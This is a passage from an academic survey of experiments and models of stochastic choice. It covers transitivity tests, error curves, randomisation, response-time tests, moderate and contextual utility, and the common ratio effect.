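Davidson and Marschak avoided estimating utilities. They recruited 17 students from a logic class at Stanford, gave each of them $2 in chips and asked them to make 319 choices over three sessions. Nearly all the choices were between two bets, each with an even chance of two gains or losses of less than 60 cents. The experimenters played out 107 of the choices for real money, and the students did not know in advance which ones.

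In a pilot study, students almost always made the same choice when a pair of bets came up again, apparently because they remembered it. Davidson and Marschak therefore never offered the same pair twice, which meant they could not estimate the probability of any individual choice. Instead, they counted how many triples of related choices formed a cycle.

Half of the triples tested whether students ranked bets consistently, and the other half whether they ranked utility differences consistently. For example, on one card, students chose between an even chance of losing 6 cents or winning 24 and an even chance of winning 5 or 13. Under expected utility, a student who prefers the first bet has a larger utility gap from 13 to 24 cents than from −6 to 5. Two more cards compared each of these gaps with the gap from 31 to 38 cents. A cycle in the three choices would mean that the student had ranked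 the gaps inconsistently.

A student who chose by tossing a coin would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. The actual rates were 10.4 percent for bets and 10.7 percent for utility differences, and no student reached 25 percent in either test. The rate of cycles fell with practice, from 13.4 percent in the first session to 7.4 percent in the third. Davidson and Marschak judged that 15 of the 17 students satisfied strong stochastic transitivity in each test, although they had to assume how choice probabilities were distributed across triples.

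An error rate that stays constant regardless of the utility difference between the options could also explain these totals. If a student has a fixed ranking and errs with probability e in each of three choices, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e). An error rate of 12 percent therefore produces cycles in 10.6 percent of triples.

Some of their other data are harder to explain in this way. In triples where no two bets differed in average winnings by more than half a cent, 20 percent of the responses were cyclical, compared with about 9 percent in all other triples. If the error rate is the same for all three choices in a triple, these figures imply error rates of about 28 and 10 percent. Near ties clearly produced more inconsistency, although the cycle rate did not fall steadily as the differences grew. It was 11 percent in triples where every difference was at least a cent.

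Davidson and Marschak also tried to predict the last choice in a triple when the first two made a cycle possible. Predicting that students would avoid the cycle was right 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for predicting that they would take the bet with the higher average winnings. This shows that students were consistent about something other than expected money, but a ranking with occasional errors would be enough to explain this consistency.

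### Why a good fit is not a test

A more direct test would estimate each person's utilities and then check whether errors become rarer as the utility difference grows. But the usual estimation methods, like Chen and Liu's, already assume this when they fit utilities to the choices.

Suppose someone decides on ten bets by tossing a coin and happens to accept seven. A utility function fitted to those decisions will tend to make her look fond of risk, so most of the bets she accepted will look like correct choices. If she tosses the coin for ten more bets, the same function will predict her choices no better than chance.

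Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani showed that estimating utilities from the same choices they are used to explain can create a false relationship between utility differences and choices. They simulated 93 people who each made 170 choices at random, with a 50 percent chance of betting each time. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person's choices and plotted betting frequency as a function of the estimated utility difference. The result was a smooth S-shaped curve, like the one expected from people who make fewer mistakes when the utility difference is larger. The curve disappeared when they estimated the utilities from half of the choices and plotted the other half.

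A smooth curve is therefore not evidence for the prediction if the same choices were used to estimate the utilities. Comparing the fit of different models does not solve the problem, because one model can fit better than the others even if all of them are wrong.

### Betting on cards

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used the same split to test real people. They recruited 96 university students and excluded three who did not understand the task. In each of 170 rounds, a student saw one red card and two black cards, drawn from separate decks numbered 1 to 10. For 10 cents, the student could bet that the next black card would be higher than the red one.

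For example, if the red card is an 8 and the two black cards are a 2 and a 4, only the 9 and the 10 among the remaining eight black cards would win. The chance of winning is a quarter, so a fair prize would be 40 cents. At a prize of 24 cents, only someone who likes risk should bet. Across the rounds, the chance of winning ranged from one in eight to certainty, and the prize ranged from half to one and a half times the fair amount.

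The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to calculate utility differences in the even-numbered rounds, then did the reverse. By this measure, the students made errors 27.31 percent of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 10 to 44 percent. They made errors in close to half of the choices when the utility difference was near zero and almost never when it was very large.

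Differences in expected money predicted the choices less well than differences in utility. Students bet more often when the average winnings were higher, but the frequency did not rise steadily. A 1 percent increase in the utility difference raised the probability of choosing the option with higher utility by 0.183 percent on average, while a 1 percent increase in the difference in expected money raised the probability of choosing the option with more expected money by 0.120 percent. Most of the students were averse to risk, so a bet with a slightly favourable prize could be about as good for them as not betting, or even worse.

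The cards also let the researchers separate the effects of money from those of numbers. In the experiment by Khaw and colleagues, a larger number on the screen always meant a larger payment. In the card experiment, a black 2 and a black 7 were equally useless against a red 8, although 7 is much closer to 8. This numerical closeness had no reliable effect on the students' errors once the researchers accounted for utility differences.

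An observer's estimate of someone's attitude to risk is never exact. Suppose a student always follows her preferences and accepts a particular bet at any prize above 44 cents, but the observer puts her threshold at 48. Her choices at 45, 46 and 47 cents will look like errors, and all of them will be near ties. The observer's mistakes could therefore produce part of the gradual curve even if the student never made any. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani got similar results with other utility functions and other assumptions about noise, but they still had to estimate preferences each time.

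### Tasks with a known right answer

This difficulty disappears when the experimenter knows which option is better. In an earlier betting experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, one option was better whatever the person's attitude to risk. Errors again became rarer as the difference between the options grew. Here, the difference in expected money predicted error rates well, and irrelevant numerical distances again had only a minor effect.

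In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) paid people to choose the longer of two lines. They analysed 14,280 choices by 119 people. The lines were between 120 and 320 pixels long and differed by 1 to 40 pixels (about half a millimetre to 2 centimetres). Participants could see only one line at a time, but they could switch between the two as often as they liked. Each extra pixel in the chosen line raised the payment by the same amount, so the experimenters knew how much money each mistake would cost.

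On average, each extra pixel of difference in length made people 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the longer line. The choice frequencies also satisfied strong stochastic transitivity in 54 of the 56 triples that Duffy and Smith could check. When they simulated people whose choices depended only on noisy impressions of length, 54 was also the typical result, so the two violations were probably due to chance.

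Error rates depended on the length of the lines as well as the size of the loss. For a given difference in pixels, the error rate rose by about 6 percentage points for every 100 pixels of length. Mistaking a line of 300 pixels for one of 320 costs exactly as much as mistaking one of 120 for one of 140, but it is easier to do.

Duffy and Smith also varied the payment, making the longest line worth $20 in half of the rounds and $10 in the other half. Doubling the payment doubled the cost of every mistake without making the lines easier to compare. At the higher payment, people looked at the lines more often and took slightly longer to choose, but they were not measurably more accurate. Only one round at each payment level counted towards their earnings, so the extra incentive in any single round was small. Still, the experiment gives much better evidence that people make fewer mistakes when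 options are easier to tell apart than that they make fewer when mistakes cost more.

### Whether people randomise on purpose

All of this assumes that people who choose differently on different occasions are making mistakes. They might instead be mixing their choices deliberately. Someone who can't decide between a safe gamble and a risky one may prefer to have some chance of each, and so choose the safe one on some occasions and the risky one on others. In that case, neither choice is an error, and the frequency of each choice reflects her favourite mixture. She would also violate independence, because under expected utility theory a mixture of two gambles is never better than both of them.

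Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva argued for this explanation in 2017. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 80 people chose between the same gambles three times, spaced far apart. Ninety percent changed their choice at least once. The experimenters then announced that they would ask each question three times in a row, and 71 percent still gave different answers at least once. When the experimenters offered to decide the choice by a coin flip for a small fee, 29 percent accepted at least once. Someone who wanted only the better gamble seems to have little reason to pay for the coin flip.

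Agranov and Ortoleva also reported that differences in expected utility did little to predict how inconsistent people were. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues traced this result to the choice of gambles. Agranov and Ortoleva had classified most of their questions as easy or hard. The expected payoffs of the two gambles differed by $15 to $60 in easy questions and by at most $7.25 in hard ones. Agranov and Ortoleva's analysis included both the utility difference and whether the question was hard. These were nearly the same thing, so accounting for hardness left little variation in utility differences that could explain inconsistency. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues plotted the original data against utility differences, people were much less consistent where the differences were small.

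They then ran three experiments of their own. In the first, 103 students in Zurich answered 37 questions four times each, most of which fell between the easy and hard ones in difficulty. The researchers used 20 other questions to estimate the students' utilities. Students were inconsistent on 50 percent of the hard questions, 16 percent of the new ones and 1.5 percent of the easy ones.

Afterwards, each student saw the 37 pairs of gambles again and chose between urns containing four balls. A ball drawn from the chosen urn would decide which gamble the student received, so an urn with three balls for one gamble and one for the other gave a 75 percent chance of the first. A student who had wanted that mixture earlier could have produced it by choosing the first gamble three times out of four.

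Students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total, and did so more often when the utility difference was small. But the mixture exactly matched their earlier choices in only 15 percent of these cases. Some mismatches are due to chance, because someone who mentally tosses a coin for each choice will not always get two heads in four tosses. Even so, students who randomised each choice with the probabilities in their chosen urns would have matched them about 41 percent of the time. In 61 percent of the mixed-urn cases, students had earlier picked the same gamble all four times, showing no sign of mixing.

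The second experiment offered 225 people a free coin flip, and in half of the questions a "tax" cut every prize by 50 percent. The tax reduced the utility difference, and coin flips rose from 4.66 to 5.48 percent of choices, a small effect in the predicted direction. Smaller utility differences don't explain the whole pattern, because people flipped the coin more often in the taxed easy questions (8.7 percent) than in the taxed hard ones (6.2 percent).

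The third experiment tested whether people would pay to randomise. The 221 participants chose a coin flip 11.9 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Three quarters of them never paid for one. Yet without the coin, they chose inconsistently in 32 percent of the questions they answered four times. The people who changed their choices most were not noticeably more likely to use the coin.

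Of the participants who had noticed that questions were repeated, 84 percent said they had tried to be consistent. Among the 31 who had not tried, ten mentioned spreading their bets or something similar, so deliberate mixing seems to be real but uncommon. Agranov and Ortoleva made the option to randomise obvious by repeating questions in a row, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people enjoy randomising in such cases. But their evidence suggests that this taste does not explain ordinary inconsistency, when the repetitions are far apart.

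### What response times add

The drift-diffusion model predicts that close choices are slow as well as error-prone, so response times provide a separate check. In the card experiment, students took about two seconds to decide on average, and they were slowest when the estimated utility difference was near zero. Response times did not show this pattern for differences in expected money. In the line experiment, people also took longer when the lines were closer in length, and their mistakes were slower than their correct choices even after Duffy and Smith accounted for how difficult the comparison was.

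Response times can also help when an observer does not know the error curve, because choice frequencies alone may not show which option a person prefers. Suppose the train seems better to the commuter than the bus by 1 unit of utility on 60 percent of mornings, and the bus seems better by 3 units on the other 40 percent. She takes the train more often, but on average the bus seems better by 0.6 units. If her misjudgements cancel out on average, she prefers the bus and makes a mistake on the mornings she takes the train.

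An observer would see a warning in her response times. If people decide faster when one option seems better by a wider margin, she will choose the bus quickly and the train slowly. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer turn this into a general test. For each deadline, such as two seconds, an observer counts how often the agent has chosen a by then and how often b. If a is ahead at some deadlines and behind at none, the agent prefers a.

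The test works because choices made before a given deadline are those in which one option seemed better by at least a certain margin. If a is never behind, then margins of any given size or more favour a at least as often as they favour b, so the average margin must favour a. The observer has to assume that wider margins produce faster choices and that the noise averages out to zero, but not that the noise is normal, logistic or even symmetric. The commuter fails the test because the bus is ahead at the early deadlines, so the observer cannot tell from her choices which option she prefers.

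If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two utility differences is larger. Suppose the commuter takes the train over the bus on 80 mornings out of 100. The train's apparent advantage is at least as large as the true utility difference on half of all mornings. Because she chooses faster when the apparent advantage is larger, these are the 50 mornings on which she chose the train fastest. In the slowest of those 50 choices, the apparent advantage equalled the true difference. If that choice took four seconds, and the same calculation for the bus and walking gives three seconds, the utility difference between the bus and walking is larger than that between the train and the bus.

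The method relies on decision time depending only on how much better one option seems, but in the experiments it also depended on other things. People in the line task became faster with practice, and the students betting on cards decided faster when the numbers were further apart, even though the gap didn't affect their chances. An observer who ignored such influences could mistake a familiar or easily read choice for a strong preference.

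### The shape of the error curve

In the card bets, the Zurich gambles and the line task, errors became rarer as the difference between the options grew, and the researchers measured that difference without using the choices they were testing. This is good evidence that errors decline gradually within each task, but not that the utility difference determines every error rate. In one Zurich question, students chose between 103 points and 98 points, both guaranteed. The utility difference was about as small as in the hard questions, but only four of the 103 students were ever inconsistent.

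The exact curve is much harder to identify. Duffy and Smith compared logistic and normal errors in 18 versions of their model, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra assumptions. Logistic errors scored better in 17. They also tested the method on simulated choices with one kind of error or the other, and it identified the right kind in at least 92 percent of the simulations.

But the simulated people were all identical, while real people differ in how well they judge lengths. If each person's errors are normal but some people are more precise than others, their combined errors can look more logistic than normal, because the less precise people still make some mistakes when the difference in length is large. In the simplest versions of the model, logistic errors fit better by 42 to 53 points. When Duffy and Smith let each person have their own precision and their own bias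 towards the left or right line, this advantage fell to 6 points in two versions, and normal errors fit better by 1 point in the third.

The scale used to measure the differences mattered at least as much as the choice between logistic and normal errors. Using the logarithm of length instead of length improved the simplest logistic model by 78 points, which was more than the advantage of logistic over normal errors. With lines, an experimenter can at least compare such scales against a ruler. With gambles, the utility scale is unknown too, and a change in the scale can compensate for a change in the curve that relates utility differences to error rates.

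The two curves differ most in how often they predict very large mistakes. If both give an error rate of 16 percent at some utility difference, then at three times that difference the normal curve predicts one error in about 740 choices and the logistic curve predicts one in about 150. Few laboratory subjects will answer enough questions to reveal such a difference. Even if they did, someone who pressed the wrong key once in 200 choices would make far more errors at that larger difference than the normal curve predicts, whatever the noise in her judgement.

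## When the utility difference does not settle the error rate

When the students in Zurich chose between 103 and 98 guaranteed points, they almost never wavered, although the utility difference was about as small as in the questions they found hardest. A Fechnerian model has to give both kinds of question about the same error rate, because it predicts errors from the utility difference alone. But the error rate also depends on how similar the options are, how far apart the prizes lie, how the agent feels about risk and whether a simple shortcut is available. Theorists can add each of these to the model, but doing so makes it harder to infer utility differences from errors.

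### Similar options are easier to compare

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example of Amos Tversky's in which the options are a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the trip to Paris with a small cash bonus. Suppose that someone chooses Paris and Rome equally often, and that a bonus of one dollar adds 0.3 to the utility of a trip. With a precision λ of 1, the logit rule predicts that she will take Paris with the dollar over Paris without it only 57 percent of the time, but she would never turn down the free dollar. Raising λ to 15 brings the figure up to 99 percent, but the rule then predicts that she will also take Paris with the dollar over Rome 99 percent of the time, even though one dollar is too little to settle a difficult choice.

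Tversky and Edward Russo tested this idea in 1969 by showing prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asking which was larger. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time when comparing the two. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time over the one with a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same.

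Choices between gambles show the same pattern most clearly when one gamble dominates the other, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given prize and a better chance of reaching some. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment from 1998 in which 92 people made 45 choices twice. In 40 of the pairs neither gamble dominated, and people changed their minds 18.4 percent of the time. In the other five, the better gamble usually had a 5-point higher chance of the best prize and a 5-point lower chance of the worst. People took the dominated gamble in only 13 of 920 choices, so they changed their minds at most 2.8 percent of the time. The gambles' average payoffs mostly differed by less in these five pairs than in the other 40, so a Fechnerian model would predict, if anything, more inconsistency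 in them.

### Dividing the utility difference by a distance

He and Natenzon study a formula that Halff proposed in 1976:

P(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b)).

Here F is an increasing error curve, as before, and d(a,b) measures how different options a and b are. It must behave like a distance, so the direct distance from a to c can never be greater than the distance through b. If F is logistic, the inmates' choices imply that the rectangles with different shapes were about 2.4 times as far apart as those with similar shapes.

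Thurstone's full equation from 1927 is a special case of this formula. His distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the judge's two reactions, √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), which is small when the reactions rise and fall together. Reactions to Paris with and without the dollar do this because whatever makes Paris seem attractive on a particular day affects both. If each standard deviation is 1 and the correlation between the two Paris trips is 0.99, the distance between them is 0.14. The distance between Paris and Rome is 1.41 if those reactions are independent. With a utility difference of 0.3 in each comparison, the traveller chooses Paris with the dollar over plain Paris 98 percent of the time, but over Rome only 58 percent of the time. The simple Case V cannot produce this result because it sets all the correlations to zero.

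The formula still restricts an agent's choices. If it takes a over b and b over c at least half the time, it must take a over c more often than the less frequent of those two choices, unless all three frequencies are equal. This follows from the distance rule. The utility difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c, while the distance between a and c is at most the sum of the corresponding distances, so the ratio of utility difference to distance for a and c cannot be below both of the other ratios. He and Natenzon prove that the converse also holds, so this condition, called moderate stochastic transitivity, is all that the model implies about choices from a finite set.

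Moderate transitivity lies between the weak and strong conditions that Davidson and Marschak tested. He and Natenzon cite experiments with female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63 percent of trials, A over C in 84 percent and B over C in 69 percent. The 69 percent violates strong transitivity, which requires at least 84, but satisfies moderate transitivity, which only requires more than 63. Moderate transitivity is also much more informative than weak transitivity. With five options whose choice probabilities all differ, it rules out more than 16 in 17 of the orderings of those probabilities that weak transitivity allows.

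However, the formula makes utility differences harder to measure. Suppose again that the commuter takes the train over the bus with probability 0.731 and the bus over walking with probability 0.881, but takes the train over walking with probability 0.8. A Fechnerian model cannot fit these numbers. The moderate utility model can, but even if we know that F is logistic, the utility gap between the bus and walking could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 1.26 times the gap between the train and the bus. We can still infer her ranking from her choices, but not which gap is larger. She might make fewer mistakes between the bus and walking than between the train and the bus because more utility is at stake, or because the bus and walking are easier to compare.

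### When the differences are between people

Experimenters often pool choices from many people, which can make a comparison look difficult when nobody found it difficult. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKats over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time and KitKats over fruit snacks only 61 percent of the time, which violates strong transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that a group of people who each always follow a fixed ranking could produce exactly these figures. In that group, 58 percent would rank KitKats first and fruit snacks last, 3 percent would rank KitKats first and M&M's last, and 39 percent would rank fruit snacks first, with most of them preferring KitKats to M&M's. The violation is therefore not enough to show that people find chocolate hard to compare with fruit.

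Differences between people cannot explain every pattern of pooled choices. If pooled choices favour a over b and b over c 90 percent of the time each, but a over c only 60 percent of the time, no mixture of people with fixed, error-free rankings will fit. At least 80 percent of them must rank a above b and b above c, and therefore choose a over c. Si proves that these figures remain impossible if people make errors, as long as each person's choice probabilities depend only on where the options lie on a single utility scale. Si developed a statistical test from such limits and applied it to the snack choices and to judgements of how similar images looked. In both cases, differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity well.

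This weakens the case for moderate utility wherever the evidence comes from pooled choices. Even with the rectangles, some inmates may have consistently seen tall shapes as larger, while others saw wide ones as larger. An experiment with 21 Caltech students, which He and Natenzon also cite, avoids most of this problem. The experimenters adjusted a safer and a riskier gamble for each student until the student chose them about equally often. They then added a third gamble, slightly better than the safer one. Students chose the third gamble over the safer one 95 percent of the time, but over the riskier one only 78 percent. Differences in taste between students are a poor explanation for this gap, since each student had been close to indifferent between the original two gambles.

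### The range of prizes

Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a different adjustment in 2011, called contextual utility. It divides the difference in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the two gambles. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount, and one gamble is worth $2 more than another on average. If the prizes run from nothing to $20, the difference is a tenth of the range. With a precision of 20 on this scale, the agent takes the better gamble 88 percent of the time. If the prizes run from nothing to $200, the same $2 is a hundredth of the range, and the agent takes the better gamble 55 percent of the time.

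This fits the finding of Khaw and colleagues that error rates depended mainly on the ratio between the sums on offer. But it also implies, implausibly, that if someone adds a one-in-a-million chance of $10,000 to both gambles, the agent should choose almost at random because the range becomes $10,000, even though the agent could ignore the addition. Contextual utility also doesn't explain why people notice dominance. Loomes and colleagues give the example of an even chance of €20 or nothing against an even chance of €20 or five cents. The utility difference is a tiny part of the range, but hardly anyone would take the first gamble.

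Wilcox's adjustment does solve a more serious problem with attitudes to risk. A common utility function for money is u(x) = (1 − exp(−rx))/r, where a larger r means greater risk aversion. Suppose agents with different values of r choose between a sure $1 and an even chance of $3 or nothing. The table uses a precision of 10 for both the logit rule and contextual utility. Δ is the utility of the sure dollar minus the expected utility of the gamble.

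| Risk aversion r | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Δ | Takes the gamble (logit rule) | Takes the gamble (contextual utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | $1.50 | −0.50 | 99% | 84% |
| 0.5 | $0.98 | 0.01 | 47% | 48% |
| 1 | $0.64 | 0.16 | 17% | 16% |
| 1.6 | $0.43 | 0.19 | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | $0.14 | 0.10 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 10 | $0.07 | 0.05 | 38% | 0.7% |

Under the logit rule, agents gamble less as their risk aversion, r, rises to about 1.6, and more as it rises further. An agent who values the gamble at only seven cents still chooses it over a dollar 38 percent of the time, and this rate approaches 50 percent as r increases. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester analysed this anomaly in 2018. An observer who took frequent gambling as a sign of boldness could misjudge which of two agents is more risk-averse.

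The anomaly comes from comparing utilities across agents. With this formula, the first fraction of a cent adds about the same utility for everyone, but no sum of money can have a utility above 1/r. When r is 10, that limit is 0.1, so Δ must be small even if the agent strongly dislikes the gamble. Each agent's unit of utility is arbitrary, and giving all agents a precision of 10 assumes that their units match. Setting the utility of $3 to 1 for everyone would fix this case, but the problem would return for gambles with other prizes, such as an even chance of $1 or $3 against a sure $2. Contextual utility avoids the problem by rescaling utility for each pair of gambles.

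Another solution is to measure the gap in money. In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare the sure sums an agent would find as good as each option. On that measure, the gap between the dollar and the gamble is 57 cents when r is 1.6 and 93 cents when r is 10, so the most cautious agents should make the fewest mistakes. This keeps the idea that larger errors are rarer but gives up the claim that an error's size is a difference in expected utility.

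### Noise in the attitude to risk

Another way to avoid the anomaly is to assume that an agent's attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next, and that the agent chooses without error given its attitude at the time. Loomes and colleagues tested this against models in which every gamble has a fixed value plus noise. They asked 274 people about six gambles, including a 25 percent chance of €84 (A), a 55 percent chance of €36 (B) and an 80 percent chance of €22 (C). On six separate occasions, each person stated what sure sum, and what chance of winning €120, would be as good as each gamble.

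If A were just a noisier gamble than C, people's answers about A should have varied more in both tasks. The average standard deviation of the sure sums fell from €4.43 for A to €3.17 for B and €2.51 for C, but the standard deviation of the matching chances rose from 3.3 percentage points for A to 5.5 for B and 7.3 for C. Shifting attitudes to risk would explain this. A cautious mood greatly reduces the sure sum people would accept for a long shot like A, but has less effect on C, which is nearly certain to pay. But when people compare A with a small chance of €120, both gambles are long shots, so the mood affects them alike.

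Loomes and colleagues conclude that Fechnerian errors are unsuitable for this kind of experiment. The result rules out noise that belongs to each gamble separately, but it is compatible with moderate utility, since C is similar to a sure sum and A is similar to a small chance of €120. They also found that people chose C in only 55 of 1,644 choices against a gamble with the same average payoff but less spread. But when they compared the sure sums each person had stated for the two gambles, C's was higher 41 percent of the time. Anyone averse to risk has a reason to prefer the other gamble, and the two are similar enough to make that reason obvious.

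Some of their data conflict with any model in which an agent has a single ranking and makes random errors. For 148 of the 274 people, the typical sure sum was higher for A than for B, but the typical matching chance was higher for B than for A. Nobody showed the opposite pattern, although random errors around a stable ranking should produce reversals in both directions. An observer would therefore attribute different utility functions to the same person depending on which question that person answered, and would count different choices as errors.

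### Shortcuts

Errors can also depend on whether a rule of thumb gives the right answer. In one experiment in *Noise and Bias*, a computer chose between a left urn, with seven black balls and three white, and a right urn, with three black and seven white. It then drew four balls from the chosen urn, replacing each one, and participants earned 15 rappen (hundredths of a Swiss franc) for guessing the urn correctly.

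Suppose the computer chooses the left urn 70 percent of the time. If the sample contains two balls of each colour, it carries no information, so the left urn still has a probability of 70 percent. If one ball is black and three are white, the right urn has a probability of 70 percent. In both cases, guessing the less likely urn loses 6 rappen on average. But someone who ignores the sample and guesses the urn that was more likely at the start will make the better guess in the first case and the worse one in the second.

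The 166 participants each made 300 guesses, with several kinds of urns and starting probabilities. They erred less often as the loss grew, whether the shortcut gave the right or wrong answer. But for losses of the same size, they erred much more often when the shortcut was wrong. They put almost twice as much weight on the starting probabilities as on the sample, whereas the laws of probability require equal weight. An observer who assumed that only Δ mattered would wrongly conclude that the participants cared less about 6 rappen in some rounds than in others.

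Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also tested whether people use a shortcut of taking any sure payment. They used 32 choices from each of 128 students in Cologne to estimate the student's utility function, then predicted the student's other choices. They counted a choice as correct if the chosen option had the higher estimated expected utility. When one option was certain, only 24 percent of choices were correct if the risky option was very slightly better, but 77 percent were correct if the sure one was very slightly better. They estimated that the share of correct choices jumped by about 55 percentage points at the point where the two options had equal utility. They found no significant jump when both options were risky. If their model is right, students used the shortcut in at least 56 percent of the choices that included a sure payment.

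The share of correct choices jumps where the utility difference crosses zero because the definition of a correct choice changes there, while the students' behaviour hardly changes. When the risky option is slightly better, only 24 percent of choices are correct, which means 76 percent of students take the sure payment. When the sure payment is slightly better, 77 percent take it. So when estimated utilities are equal, students take the sure payment about three quarters of the time instead of half, which is good evidence against expected utility with evenly balanced noise. A shortcut could explain this, but so could a real preference for certainty, which rank-dependent theory allows. The urns are better evidence for shortcuts because the correct answer there doesn't depend on tastes.

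### The common ratio effect as a product of noise

The same question arises with the common ratio effect, in which people switch from a sure sum to a riskier option when an experimenter scales down all the chances. Noise can produce some of this switching, as the earlier calculation showed. If the sure sum has a utility advantage of Δ = 2, dividing all the chances by four cuts the share of people choosing it from 88 to 62 percent under the logit rule, without any violation of expected utility.

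Christina McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that noise could explain most of the evidence for the common ratio effect. In about four fifths of the 143 experiments in a recent survey, the share of people choosing the safe option fell when the chances were scaled down, which is what we would expect from noise if people prefer the sure sum. The researchers therefore asked people for valuations instead of choices. For example, a person might be asked which sure sum is as good as an 80 percent chance of $30, and which prize, at a 40 percent chance, is as good as a 32 percent chance of $30. Expected utility requires the same answer to both. The answers differed from person to person but showed no systematic common ratio effect overall.

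*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, by Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid, objects that noise can distort average valuations too. Suppose an agent's utility for money is its square root, so the right answer to both questions is $19.20. If the agent overstates or understates the gamble's utility by 1 with equal probability, its answers to the first question are $28.96 and $11.44, which average $20.20. In the second question, the prize has only a 40 percent chance, so the same error changes the utility of the prize by 2.5. The answers are now $47.36 and $3.54, which average $25.45. This agent maximises expected utility apart from its errors, but its average answers show a common ratio effect.

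Equal errors push the averages towards the effect, so they cannot explain why McGranaghan and colleagues did not find it. In this example, errors could hide the effect only if they were less than 40 percent as large in the scaled-down question. Another test is to count how often one valuation exceeds the other. This avoids the problem with averages but requires the errors in the two questions to be jointly symmetric. People's valuations may also differ systematically from their choices, as they did in the experiment by Loomes and colleagues.

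### Testing for a change of majority

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend checking whether the majority choice changes after scaling. An agent that prefers the sure sum should still take the safer option at least half the time then, however small Δ becomes. By this standard, 41 percent of the 143 experiments show a common ratio effect and 7 percent show the reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, each effect appears in 10 percent of cases.

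The choice of prizes may account for part of this difference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent whose preferences include the effect and gave it 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It changed its preferred option in only 383 of them, and in all of those the sure sum was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the average payoff of the gamble. Earlier experimenters had mostly used combinations in this range, while McGranaghan and colleagues had used a wider range. The effect can therefore be real even if it is uncommon across all possible gambles.

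The majority test is reliable for one agent but not for a mixed group. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer the sure sum with Δ = 2, and the other 40 percent prefer the gamble with a difference twice as large. Under the logit rule, 54 percent of all choices are safe at first, but only 48 percent are safe after the chances are divided by four. The majority changes even though everyone maximises expected utility with some noise.

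Noise of this kind can reduce a group's safe share by half at most. Someone who prefers the sure sum takes it at most 100 percent of the time before scaling, and takes the safer option at least 50 percent of the time afterwards. Someone who prefers the gamble takes the safer option more often after scaling, because her errors increase. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, the safe share fell from 80 to 35 percent when they divided the chances by four. Noise could have reduced it only to 40 percent, whatever the error curve, but that is close enough to 35 that sampling error might explain the difference in a small group. Logistic errors could have reduced it only to about 56 percent, however people's preferences vary, so the logit rule does not explain their result.

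All of this assumes that the noise is in the value of the whole gamble. If it is instead in the agent's utilities for the prizes, dividing the chances by four also divides the effect of the noise by four, and the safe share should not change. A fall from 88 to 62 percent would then be evidence against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think putting the noise in the utilities is the better way to add randomness to expected utility theory, partly because an agent with noisy utilities never chooses a dominated gamble. Subjects in the 1998 experiment almost never chose one, which supports them on that point.

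### Preference or shortcut

Repeated choices by the same person avoid the problem of mixed groups. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich answer each of 18 questions 11 times. One question offered 16 francs for certain or an 80 percent chance of 21 francs, and its pair offered a 25 percent chance of 16 francs or a 20 percent chance of 21 francs. The experimenters used the response-time test from *Time will tell*, which identifies a preference only if, by every deadline, one option has been chosen at least as often as the other. The test identified a preference in almost 90 percent of cases.

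They tested three common-ratio designs. Among students whose preferences they could identify in both questions, 61, 65 and 52 percent preferred the riskier option after scaling, compared with 9, 12 and 14 percent when the safe option was certain. These figures are hard to explain by noise, because someone with Δ = 2 would choose the risky option in at least six of 11 scaled-down repetitions only about 20 percent of the time. The other form of the certainty effect, modelled on Allais's choices, was weaker. The share preferring the riskier option rose from 37 to 52 percent in one design and from 34 to 53 percent in another, but did not change significantly in the third.

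Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the effects come from true preferences. But in their test, they assume that errors average out to zero for each pair of options. A shortcut that draws people towards sure payments breaks this assumption. If someone takes the 16 francs quickly and often because the payment is certain, the test will indicate that she prefers it, even if she would choose the gamble after thinking about it.

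*Noise and Bias*, which shares two authors with this paper, treats the same attraction to certainty as a shortcut that interferes with expected utility. On that account, many choices of the sure payment are errors, while on this paper's account they are correct. Both papers give good reasons to think that noise alone does not produce the common ratio effect, but neither shows whether the students would regret taking the 16 francs.

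## What ordinal-only models can and cannot predict

An ordinalist can describe what the students in Zurich did without mentioning utility differences, whether they took the 16 francs because they preferred it or because they used a shortcut. A ranking predicts a lot of behaviour on its own, and theorists have found ways to add errors or changes of mind to it without saying how far apart the options are. These models are not enough when an agent has to weigh a gain against a loss, as it must in most choices between gambles.

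### What follows from a ranking alone

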